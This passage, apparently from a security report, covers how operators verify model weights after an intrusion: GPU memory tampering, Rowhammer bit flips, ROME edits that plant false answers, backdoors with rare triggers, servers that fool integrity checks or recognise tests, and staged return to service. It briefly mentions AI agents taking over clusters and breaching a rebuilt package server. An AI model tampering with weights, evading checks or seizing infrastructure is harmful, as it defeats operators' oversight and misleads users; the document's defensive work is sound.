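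NVIDIA said it had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing that the industry didn't already know. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, called the technique fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks but saw no reason to doubt the results. The dispute is mostly about whether the technique is new, which matters less to an operator than the fact that it also works on model weights.

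The main memory access protection that NVIDIA says can block the attack is the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), a part of the processor that limits which memory each device can reach. After an intrusion, the operator has to check that the IOMMU is still on. NVIDIA's security testers found a BMC that could write directly to the flash chip holding the host's firmware settings, and they used it to turn off secure boot. An intruder who controlled a BMC like that might be able to turn off memory protections too.

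The easiest way in is through the host's operating system and graphics drivers, rather than a DPU or BMC, according to Geller (2026) in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*. An intruder with root access to the host can reach GPU memory through the driver. They may not need root if they can add code to the inference server, which already has permission to write to the weights.

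Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, describe a malicious Python module that does this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a technique for changing what a model states about a particular subject. ROME adds the product of two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, to one of the model's weight matrices, *W*:

*W*′ = *W* + *uv*ᵀ.

For an input *x*, the matrix's output changes by *u* times the number *v* · *x*. That number is large when *x* resembles *v* and close to zero for most unrelated inputs, so the model gives a false answer about one subject and behaves almost normally otherwise.

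Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a sensor that traces each program run on a GPU back to the Python code that launched it. They report that the sensor detected the attack in their laboratory. This tracing would greatly help investigators, as long as the host's kernel has not been compromised.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Researchers at the University of Toronto have shown that an attacker can change GPU memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. Reading some rows rapidly can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a bit flips, an effect known as Rowhammer.

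*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports eight bit flips in an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker could run ordinary programs on a GPU shared with the victim, and error correction was off. A single flip cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

Flipping one bit can do so much damage because the 16-bit format the researchers attacked stores part of each weight as a five-bit exponent. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.12 becomes 7,864. An operator would soon notice if this made the model useless. But Lin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which bit flips planted backdoors, which ordinary tests would be much less likely to reveal.

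*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026) aimed the bit flips at the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can use. An ordinary program corrupted its own entries and gained access to all of the GPU's memory. The researchers then changed one branch in the code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and model accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were unchanged, so hashing them would not have detected the attack.

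They also gained root access to the host with the IOMMU enabled, by corrupting data that the GPU is allowed to write and that its driver trusts. An IOMMU can keep a device out of the rest of memory, but it doesn't make the driver check what the device writes in the permitted area.

Both papers assumed that error correction was off. This feature stores extra bits that let the GPU repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory, or detect two. It can slow a GPU of this type by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. NVIDIA recommended turning it on as a defence against Rowhammer.

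Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, showed that error correction isn't enough on the A6000. With error correction off, they found between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 GPUs. They could turn it on only for the A6000, because the company that rented them the other GPUs didn't offer the option. In four of the A6000's memory banks, they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and one that it missed, even with error correction on.

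In the case it missed, three bits had flipped in one block. The pattern looked like a single error somewhere else, so the GPU flipped a fourth bit and counted the error as corrected. The detected errors were also dangerous, because programs could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped them. The researchers gained root access to the host with both the missed and the detected errors. The detected errors allowed this only with the IOMMU off, a setting the researchers describe as common on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

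The same attack caused no bit flips on the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and several other GPUs. It also caused none on the A30, which uses the stacked memory (HBM) found in the GPUs that run most large models. However, the A30 was the only GPU with HBM in the test, and a different attack pattern might work where this one failed.

Reloading the weights from a clean file after a recovery repairs any flipped bits. The operator then has to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU and watch its error counts. A sudden rise in corrected errors could reveal an attack, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. An intruder with root access can change the weights more easily by other means.

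### Hashing weights as they load and in memory

The simplest direct check is to have the loader compute each file's digest as it reads the file and stop if the digest differs from the one in the manifest. The loader should hash the same bytes it passes to the GPU, not read the file a second time.

This check ends when the data leave the loader. To check what reached the GPUs, the operator can load the verified checkpoint on a clean server with the same software, settings and number of GPUs, and record digests of the weights in each GPU's memory. If the conversion is deterministic, every other server with that setup should produce the same digests. The operator needs a new record after changing the number format or merging an adapter. Because of the cuBLAS attack, the operator should also hash the GPU's program code. The memory that holds users' current conversations has to be left out because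 it changes constantly.

Hashing GPU memory needn't take long. Assuming each GPU can hash separate pieces in parallel at a combined 100 gigabytes a second, checking 17.5 gigabytes would take less than a fifth of a second. A server could repeat this every few minutes without users noticing.

It is harder to find something trustworthy to compute the digest.

| What computes the digest | What could produce a false match |
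|---|---|
| The loader on the host | A compromised kernel or loader, or a change made after loading |
| A program on the GPU | A compromised driver that runs a different program or directs it to a clean copy |
| Another machine that reads GPU memory over the network | A compromised driver, network card or DPU that sends it other data |
| Attested software in a protected virtual machine | A flaw in that software, or in the hardware that protects it |

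A compromised server might also return the expected digest without hashing anything. To prevent this, the checking machine can send a nonce that the server has to include in the hash, and compute the same value from its own copy of the weights. The server then needs the genuine weights to pass the check, but it could store them separately and run inference with altered weights. An 80-gigabyte GPU that holds 17.5 gigabytes of weights has room for a second copy.

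Before the server returns to work, the operator can make this harder by filling the rest of its GPU memory with random data and then hashing the full contents. The altered server would have to fetch the missing data from elsewhere, such as the host's memory. At 50 gigabytes a second, fetching 17.5 gigabytes adds about a third of a second, so the checking machine would have to time the reply precisely.

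### How much does a spot-check find?

An outside machine may not be able to read all the weights often. Over a 10-gigabit management network, copying 140 gigabytes takes almost two minutes and fills the connection. Copying a random 1% takes about a second.

Suppose the memory contains *N* blocks, of which *k* are altered, and the operator checks *n* at random. The chance of finding at least one altered block is approximately

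1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ.

If one of a million blocks has been altered, checking 10,000 of them at random finds it only 1% of the time. The chance of detection rises quickly if the change affects more blocks.

| Altered blocks out of 1,000,000 | Chance that a sample of 10,000 finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 21 | 19% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 4,096 | Over 99.99% |

The number of altered blocks depends on how the server stores the weights, so the number of altered weights doesn't predict it well. The Lazarus backdoor changed seven neurons in a model with eight billion weights, which fill a million 16-kilobyte blocks when stored at two bytes each. Each neuron has two lists of incoming weights and one of outgoing weights. Many servers store the incoming lists each in one place but spread the outgoing list's 4,096 entries over as many rows. Changing even one neuron can then alter about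 4,096 blocks, and the spot-check will almost certainly find the change. If the server stores each outgoing list in one place too, changing all seven neurons may alter only 21 blocks, and the spot-check's chance of finding the change falls to 19%.

A ROME edit is also easy to find, because it can change every number in a large matrix. A single Rowhammer flip is harder to find because it changes only one block. If the operator keeps taking new random samples, the chance of having found that block reaches 95% after 300 samples, or five hours at one sample a minute. The operator must not reveal which blocks are next until the server has to send them, or an intruder could restore those blocks before they are checked.

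### Recomputing answers on a trusted machine

The operator can also check the server's responses. They save some of the users' prompts and the responses, along with the probability the server reported for each response token. They then run the verified model over the same text on a trusted machine to compute each token's probability given the preceding text. If the server reported 90% for a token and the trusted machine computes 89.9%, the two probably used the same weights, but if the trusted machine computes 40%, something differs. This takes less machine time than generating the response again, because the machine already has all the tokens and can process them together.

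Recomputing answers checks the whole path from the weight file to the answer, including settings that a memory digest would miss. If an intruder altered one answer in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 answers would have about a 63% chance of including at least one altered answer.

Two servers running the same weights seldom produce exactly the same numbers. The rounding differences that make training hard to repeat also affect serving, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is processing together. The effect is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens have probabilities of 40.01% and 40.00%, it can reverse their order. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too. The trusted machine should therefore evaluate the text the server produced instead of generating its own answer and comparing the two.

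Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, with the sampling code set to always choose the most probable token. They got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

They then replaced the main GPU kernels with deterministic ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds instead of 26. That is a considerable slowdown for a busy service, but an operator could use these kernels on only a few servers, or only while checking a recovered cluster. The trusted machine normally needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the server to match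 its results exactly.

### Tests that tolerate honest differences

Most servers don't use deterministic kernels, so researchers have developed tests that allow for small numerical differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) has the server save a compact record of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer for each group of 32 tokens in an answer. A checker then recomputes the activations and confirms that they closely match the record. In the paper's tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or number precision and raised no false alarms, even when the server and the checker used different types of GPU.

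The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes for a 500-token answer. An operator serving a million such answers a day could store each day's records in about 4 gigabytes. If someone later complained about an answer, the operator could check it, provided they had also kept its text.

A valid record of activations doesn't prove that the genuine model generated the answer. An altered server could generate the answer with a tampered model, then run the genuine model over the finished text and save its activations. The checker also has to test whether the genuine model would have generated those tokens.

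Karvonen and colleagues' *DiFR* (2025) addresses this by controlling the random numbers used for sampling. Suppose a model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A simple sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses A below 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.8, and C above that. If the checker knows that the number was 0.37, the token has to be A. Without the number, all three tokens would look plausible, so an altered server could return any of them. The operator should set the seed that produces these numbers, because a compromised server could search for one that justifies its output.

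The test needed 300 output tokens to detect models with weights rounded to 4 bits. Its AUC was above 0.999, meaning that a batch of answers from an altered model looked more suspicious than one from the unaltered model in more than 99.9% of comparisons. A second version, which compares compressed activations, achieved the same AUC with two tokens, but it requires the server to send extra data.

A customer of a cloud service may have only the model's answers to check. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared samples of a service's answers with samples from a trusted copy of the model. Their test measures how much the two sets of text differ overall and whether chance could explain the difference. It had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes to the model, using an average of 10 samples per prompt.

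In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a conventional false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would explain only one or two of these. The providers might have compressed the models or changed the settings, so the differences don't prove that anyone tampered with them. An operator checking their own servers can investigate such differences much more easily than a customer can.

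### Dormant backdoors and servers that recognise tests

Rounding all the weights to 4 bits affects almost every answer, so a few hundred tokens are enough to detect it. A dormant backdoor is much harder to detect. If its trigger occurs in one request a day and the operator recomputes 1% of requests, there is a 1% chance each day that the operator recomputes that request. On all other requests, the altered model can give the same tokens as the original, with probabilities that differ by less than the normal variation between servers running the original weights.

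With deterministic kernels, a checker that compares activations exactly might detect an altered neuron even without the trigger, because the alteration could slightly change the last digits. Rounding may hide some of these differences, but the alteration would go undetected only if rounding hid them at every position of every checked answer. This check wouldn't detect a trigger in the serving code that left the model unchanged and replaced the answer only when a certain phrase appeared, because the calculation would match exactly for any other prompt.

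An altered server might also detect tests and answer them with the genuine model. Test prompts are often repeated, sent at regular times, or sent from an address the intruder knows. The operator would do better to choose which real requests to check after the server has answered them, so that the server can't treat them differently.

Something outside the inference server also has to save the requests and answers. If the server keeps its own log, it can record genuine answers while sending users altered ones. A gateway on a clean machine can keep a better log, but that log will miss changes made after the gateway, for example by a compromised network device, so it is best kept close to the user. A few customers could also send the operator the answers they received, to compare with the gateway's copy.

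### Releasing the key only to an attested host

Confidential computing can link the check of the stored file to the attestation of the host. The inference server runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the rest of the host, including its administrators. A supported GPU protects its own memory in a similar way. The operator encrypts the stored weights and keeps the key on a separate key server. Loading then takes five steps.

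1. The software in the virtual machine creates a new key pair. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
2. The processor signs a report that contains the software's measurements, a nonce from the key server and a digest of the new public key. The GPU supplies its own report.
3. The key server compares both reports with its reference values.
4. If they match, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the new public key, so that only this virtual machine can read it.
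5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

A host that fails attestation can't read the weights. Once the weights are loaded, the protected memory should also block the kind of access Eclypsium used, because a DPU isn't allowed to read or change that memory. NVIDIA introduced this mode for GPUs with the H100 generation, so the four older models that GPUThor affected don't have it.

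The key's release alone shows that the approved software could read the weights, but not that it used them to answer users. The software has to reject any weights with an unexpected digest, and the measurements have to cover the runtime settings as well as the code. Otherwise an intruder could start the approved software with a different adapter or a biased sampler and still pass the check.

Encryption doesn't replace the signed manifest. Anyone with the encryption key can encrypt an altered model that decrypts without an error. If the intruder might have copied the key from a server during the compromise window, the operator has to encrypt the weights again with a new key and check the decrypted files against the manifest.

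Users also need to know that they are connected to the attested machine, since an intruder could redirect their requests to another server. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. A company that serves its model through a website can't easily do the same, because an ordinary browser doesn't check attestation reports.

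The key server becomes an attractive target because an intruder who can add a measurement to its approved list can get the key to the weights for their own software without breaking any hardware protection. The operator should rebuild the key server alongside the identity systems, before any GPU host, and restore the approved list from a copy the intruder couldn't reach.

Physical attacks such as TEE.fail remain possible, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* notes that Nvidia, like Intel and AMD, excludes them from the protection it promises. A flaw in the approved software is a more likely problem after a network intrusion. An intruder who exploits one can change the weights from inside the protected machine after the key server has approved it. Restarting and re-attesting each server regularly, for example daily, limits how long such a change lasts. Rehashing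 GPU memory between restarts could reveal the change sooner, but only if the intruder hasn't also altered the program that computes the digest.

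## What evidence is enough to return to service?

Each check leaves some doubt, so someone has to decide whether the combined results are good enough to let users back in. How much evidence is enough depends on the intruder's skill and access, and on how much harm the model could do if the checks missed something. The same results may justify restarting a chat assistant but not an agent that can run commands.

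Michael Scovetta of Microsoft told Help Net Security that a company should work out how it uses an open-weight model, where that use could cause harm, and what proof and safeguards the risk calls for.

### Matching the evidence to the intruder

A study by RAND (2024) sorts attackers into five categories, from amateurs to the best-resourced state teams, and proposes a security level to withstand each. According to RAND's announcement of the study (2024), for example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

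Figures like these can help an operator judge who broke in. Suppose amateurs attempt such an attack 20 times for every attempt by a leading state. A state is then behind about 5% of attempts, but its share of the successful ones is at least

0.8 / (0.8 + 20 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

A successful exploit makes it considerably more likely that a state was responsible, but doesn't prove it. The estimates behind this conclusion are rough. RAND averaged them from interviews with 32 experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the attack routes.

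If the intruder was an opportunist who used a public exploit, the operator may only need to rebuild the affected hosts, replace the credentials and compare the weights with a trusted manifest. An organised criminal group has the time to plant something in firmware, so the operator also needs attestation and a separate reading of the disks. If the intruder may have been a leading state, the operator should replace any part whose firmware they can't check independently. The intruder may be more skilled than investigators observe, because a capable team may use a simple exploit when one works.

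Banerjee and Aarne's list of likely attackers includes misaligned AI agents as well as states, insiders and terrorists. Agents don't fit neatly into categories based on human groups. Agents took over several of Hugging Face's clusters within hours, so it makes more sense to judge them by what they did than by who was running them.

RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, but some of its recommendations also help after tampering. For example, keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems leaves fewer copies to check. Hardening interfaces against exfiltration, however, does little to stop someone from replacing a file.

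RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. They address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible, and an organisation can introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. A company that has just had a break-in can't keep its service offline that long, so SL3 is more useful as preparation than as a test for returning to service.

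RAND's summary doesn't break the 262 controls down into theft, tampering and recovery. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which covers all three. *Contingency Planning (CP)*, from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, lists 49 controls and enhancements from the catalogue for contingency planning alone. An operator who adopts SL3 should check which of the catalogue's integrity and recovery controls SL3 includes.

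RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) explicitly covers integrity at the highest security level. It describes data centers designed to run models safely even when the most capable states attack. They have strictly separated systems and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. They also need fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

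### A cluster of 64 hosts

Suppose a company serves one model from 64 GPU hosts. It offers a chat assistant, which can only write text, and a coding agent, which can change customers' software. A criminal group had root on four hosts for ten days and used a credential stored there to read the weight store. Investigators find no credentials on those hosts for the other 60 hosts, the control plane or the management network. The company takes both services offline while it checks.

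| Layer | Evidence obtained | Doubt that remains | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four compromised hosts | None yet, so the company takes them out of the cluster | Their firmware | Head of infrastructure |
| The other 60 hosts | No known path from the four; attestation and separate disk scans pass | A path that investigators missed; firmware that attestation doesn't cover | Incident commander |
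| Control plane | Settings match an outside copy; separate logs show no unexpected administrator logins | Gaps in the logs | Head of infrastructure |
| Credentials | The company has replaced them and confirmed that the old ones fail | A credential missing from the inventory | Head of identity systems |
| Stored weights | Every digest matches an offline signed manifest | Tampering before the signature | Model release manager |
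| Weights in GPU memory | Digests match those from a clean server | A host that returns false digests | Head of model serving |
| Answers | A trusted machine reproduces the probabilities for a sample | Rare triggers | Head of product safety |

Each person's signed statement about a layer includes the remaining doubt, because calling the layer "clean" would hide that doubt from whoever makes the final decision. An executive with the authority to accept the possible loss should make that decision, because the engineers can estimate the risk but can't decide how much of it the company should take.

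Removing the four hosts costs the company only 6% of its capacity. It can reopen without them and rewrite their firmware later.

The other 60 hosts are a harder decision. Suppose the incident commander thinks there is a 2% chance that the group reached them by an unknown path and left an implant, and that the checks would catch 80% of such implants. Passing the checks lowers the chance to about 0.4%, by the earlier formula for a search that finds nothing. The expected loss is then about $8,000 if an implant would cost $2 million through the chat assistant, or about $800,000 if it would cost $200 million through the coding agent. Rebuilding all 60 hosts at $2,000 each costs $120,000.

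The company can therefore reopen the chat assistant on the existing hosts, but it should rebuild hosts before restarting the coding agent. It moves the hosts in batches to a second environment with separate credentials and runs the coding agent only there.

The company also has to assume that the group copied the weights. With a copy, the group can look for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, with nobody watching and no limit on attempts. Confirming that the digests match doesn't reduce that risk, so the company should watch for new attacks that use such prompts after it restores service.

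### What changes if the intruder could write to the store?

Suppose the stolen credential also let the group change files in the weight store. The digests still match the manifest, but this shows only that the files are right today. The group could have installed an altered checkpoint on the third day and put the original back on the sixth. To find out what the servers loaded in between, the company needs the store's version history from a separate account, or a copy of GPU memory from before the restart.

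The write access may also bring the other 60 hosts into scope. If the inference server accepts file formats that can run code, or runs code supplied with the model, an altered checkpoint could have compromised every host that loaded it. If the server accepts only safetensors files and runs no supplied code, the checkpoint could have done this only by exploiting a flaw in the loader.

| Decision | Read access only | Read and write access |
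|---|---|---|
| Can the company reopen without a trusted manifest? | Possibly, if reliable records show that the credential couldn't write | No; it needs a clean copy or an older checkpoint |
| Can the chat assistant reopen on the 60 hosts before a rebuild? | Yes | No, if loading a model could run code |
| Which past answers need review? | Those from the four hosts, about 6% | Those from every host that loaded a model during the ten days |
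| What about models fine-tuned from the store during the ten days? | Keep them if they didn't pass through the four hosts | Train them again from a verified original |
| Who approves the weights? | The model release manager | The manager and a second person from outside the team |

The four hosts are still handled the same way, since their firmware was already in doubt. The coding agent was going to wait for rebuilt hosts anyway. The largest change for users is that the chat assistant may have to wait too.

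Reviewing past answers can take longer than repairing the system. If the company kept users' requests and answers in a log that the attackers couldn't reach, it can recompute a sample of the answers on a trusted machine. Otherwise it may have to tell customers that it doesn't know which model answered them.

### A staged return

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a gradual return with verification criteria, approvals from leadership, closer monitoring and scheduled reviews. It leaves the stages and thresholds to the operator. With a million requests a day, the company in the example might use these:

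1. One isolated host answers saved requests, with fake credentials and no internet access.
2. The chat assistant takes 1% of real traffic.
3. It takes 10%, and then all of it.
4. The coding agent returns on rebuilt hosts, but a person approves each change it proposes.
5. The coding agent gets its other permissions back one at a time.

The length of each stage determines how rare a problem it can reveal. If harmful behaviour occurs at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent requests is about e⁻ʳⁿ. This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* requests without a problem, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

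3 / *n*,

provided that its monitoring would notice each case. One day at 1% of traffic gives 10,000 requests and a limit of about one in 3,300. A week at full traffic gives seven million and a limit of about one in 2.3 million. Neither says much about a trigger that the intruder hasn't used yet, which is why the coding agent's permissions come back last.

Before it reopens, the company should decide which events will make it stop the service again, while nobody is under pressure to explain an alarm away. Some events should stop the service at once, such as a weight digest that doesn't match, an attempt to use a revoked credential, or an unexplained connection from a GPU host.

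Other signals are noisy and need a threshold. Suppose one in 1,000 recomputed answers failed the comparison before the intrusion because of ordinary numerical differences. If the company now checks 10,000 answers a day, it should expect about ten failures a day even without tampering. If failures are independent, stopping at 20 would cause a false alarm on about 0.3% of days. If tampering raised the average to 30, the company would have about a 98% chance of stopping on the first day.

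Any engineer on duty should be able to stop the service alone, but restarting it should take two people. The stopping condition also has to cover the route the intruder used. At OpenAI, agents found a new way through the rebuilt package server within about two days.

### Is another day of checks worth it?

Another day of checks is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the cost of staying closed that day. Suppose staying closed costs $500,000 a day, and one more day of checks would lower the chance of serving from an altered system from 2% to 1%. If serving from an altered system would cost $20 million, the extra day reduces the expected loss by $200,000, so the company should reopen. At $100 million, the reduction is $1 million, so it should wait.

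Some checks also take much longer than others. Comparing the stored weights of one model takes minutes, while rewriting firmware on 60 hosts can take days. The company should start with whatever removes the most doubt per hour, and can often run several checks at once.

Delaying the return to service harms customers as well as losing revenue. A hospital that relies on the model may have to go back to a slower procedure, and some customers will switch to another provider without knowing whether its servers are any safer. A limited service can reduce these harms while the checks continue. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to suggest changes but not make them.

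The harm from serving from a system that may still be compromised can grow every day it runs. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a subverted coding agent, the developer discovers the problem only after nine months. By then its customers can't tell safe code from poisoned code and have to rewrite years of software. On a smaller scale, an agent that makes 10,000 changes a day would leave 300,000 to review after a month, which would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each.

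If the company records which model version made each code change, it can at least find the affected code later. A model that gives medical advice, or other answers people act on, should face a stricter test before it returns to service, because the company can't undo an answer once someone has acted on it.

### What to prepare before an intrusion

Most of the evidence in the 64-host case depends on records the company made before the break-in. SP 800-53 has a control for nearly all of them:

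| Preparation | What it lets the operator do later | Related control |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifests outside the operator's ordinary accounts | Recognise altered weights | SI-7, integrity |
| Firmware inventory with digests | Recognise altered or outdated firmware | CM-8, component inventory |
| Logs that the intruder can't edit | Date the intrusion and rule machines out | AU-9, protection of audit information |
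| Write-once backups | Restore the weights and settings | CP-9, system backup |
| Spare hosts | Rebuild without closing the service | CP-2(2), capacity planning |
| Release approval by two people | Tell an authorised release from a swap | CM-5(4), dual authorisation |

These controls are general, so the operator has to deliberately apply them to model files. An integrity check that covers the operating system but skips the weight store could satisfy an auditor and still fail to detect a swapped checkpoint.

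The manifests, logs and backups belong in an account whose administrators and logins are separate from the cluster's. To test this separation, the operator can check whether the cluster's most powerful administrator could delete them, since an intruder with the same rights could do so too.

Two-person approval fails if an intruder can forge both identities, for example with a stolen token-signing key like the one taken from Hugging Face. The approvers can avoid this by each signing the model's root digest with their own hardware key, because those signatures don't depend on the identity system.

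For firmware, Cyber Security News suggests listing all GPUs and BMCs, collecting their firmware digests and starting attestation trials within the first 30 days. Its checklist promotes a company that sells such inventories, but operators can collect much of this information with the manufacturers' own tools. Cyber Security News also cites advice from Canada's Cyber Centre to keep lists of software and, where possible, AI components, with their origin and version, and to update them whenever a system changes.

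Investigators will also need to reconstruct what the model did. In a talk abstract published by NIST (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that recovery must produce evidence for governance as well as repair systems, and that forensics fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. For a model server, this could include the model's root digest, the runtime settings, the prompt and the random seed for each answer. Privacy rules may limit how long the operator can keep the prompts.

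The operator should also test restoration procedures regularly, as CoSAI advises. A rehearsal on one spare host could show that a backup lacks a tokenizer, or that nobody can find the public key for checking the manifest.

### Where current guidance is silent

CoSAI's framework goes further on AI than most incident response guidance. It recommends encrypting checkpoints, backing up models, saving copies of the weights as evidence, and rolling back to "secure versions", but its recovery steps don't explain how to establish that a version is secure by comparing the weights with a digest or signature. Before a model returns to service, CoSAI asks for tests of robustness, bias, performance and fairness, and a backdoored model could pass all of them.

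CoSAI also advises logging the model's name and version to detect an unauthorised swap. If an intruder replaces a file and keeps its name, the log will look normal. Logging the root digest as well would catch the swap, as long as a trustworthy program computes it from the files the server loads.

The framework's example table of responsibilities lists who takes a model offline, but not who returns it to service. Its six sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, malicious prompts, attacks on an agent's memory or documents, and stolen cloud credentials, but not altered weight files.

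The Coalition for Secure AI has published the missing check in a separate document, its guide to signing models. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced that guide together with the incident response framework. An operator can combine the two by requiring a valid signature and a match with the approved release before the first stage of the return to service.

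*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies in several countries, is more specific about model files. It advises operators to check the origin and integrity of artefacts with signatures and checksums, and to keep hashes and encrypted copies of each model release in a tamper-proof location. Following this advice would give operators most of what they need to check stored weights after a break-in. But it is mainly a deployment guide, so it doesn't set out how much evidence to require before returning to service.

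NIST's SP 800-234 tailors 60 security controls from SP 800-53 to high-performance computing clusters, where ordinary security measures can slow the machines down too much (NIST, 2026). The release notice, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, lists AI training among the uses of these systems and safeguarding AI models among the reasons to secure them. The controls build on NIST's moderate baseline, which is meant for systems whose failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. An operator of a very capable model may need the high baseline, and in either case has to decide separately which weights are allowed to run on the cluster.

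Banerjee and Aarne recommend that NIST write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance for protecting AI systems throughout their development and use. NIST may be starting to work on this. In slides on AI incident response, it asks whether existing guidance is sufficient and proposes, as one of two first projects, to update cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI.
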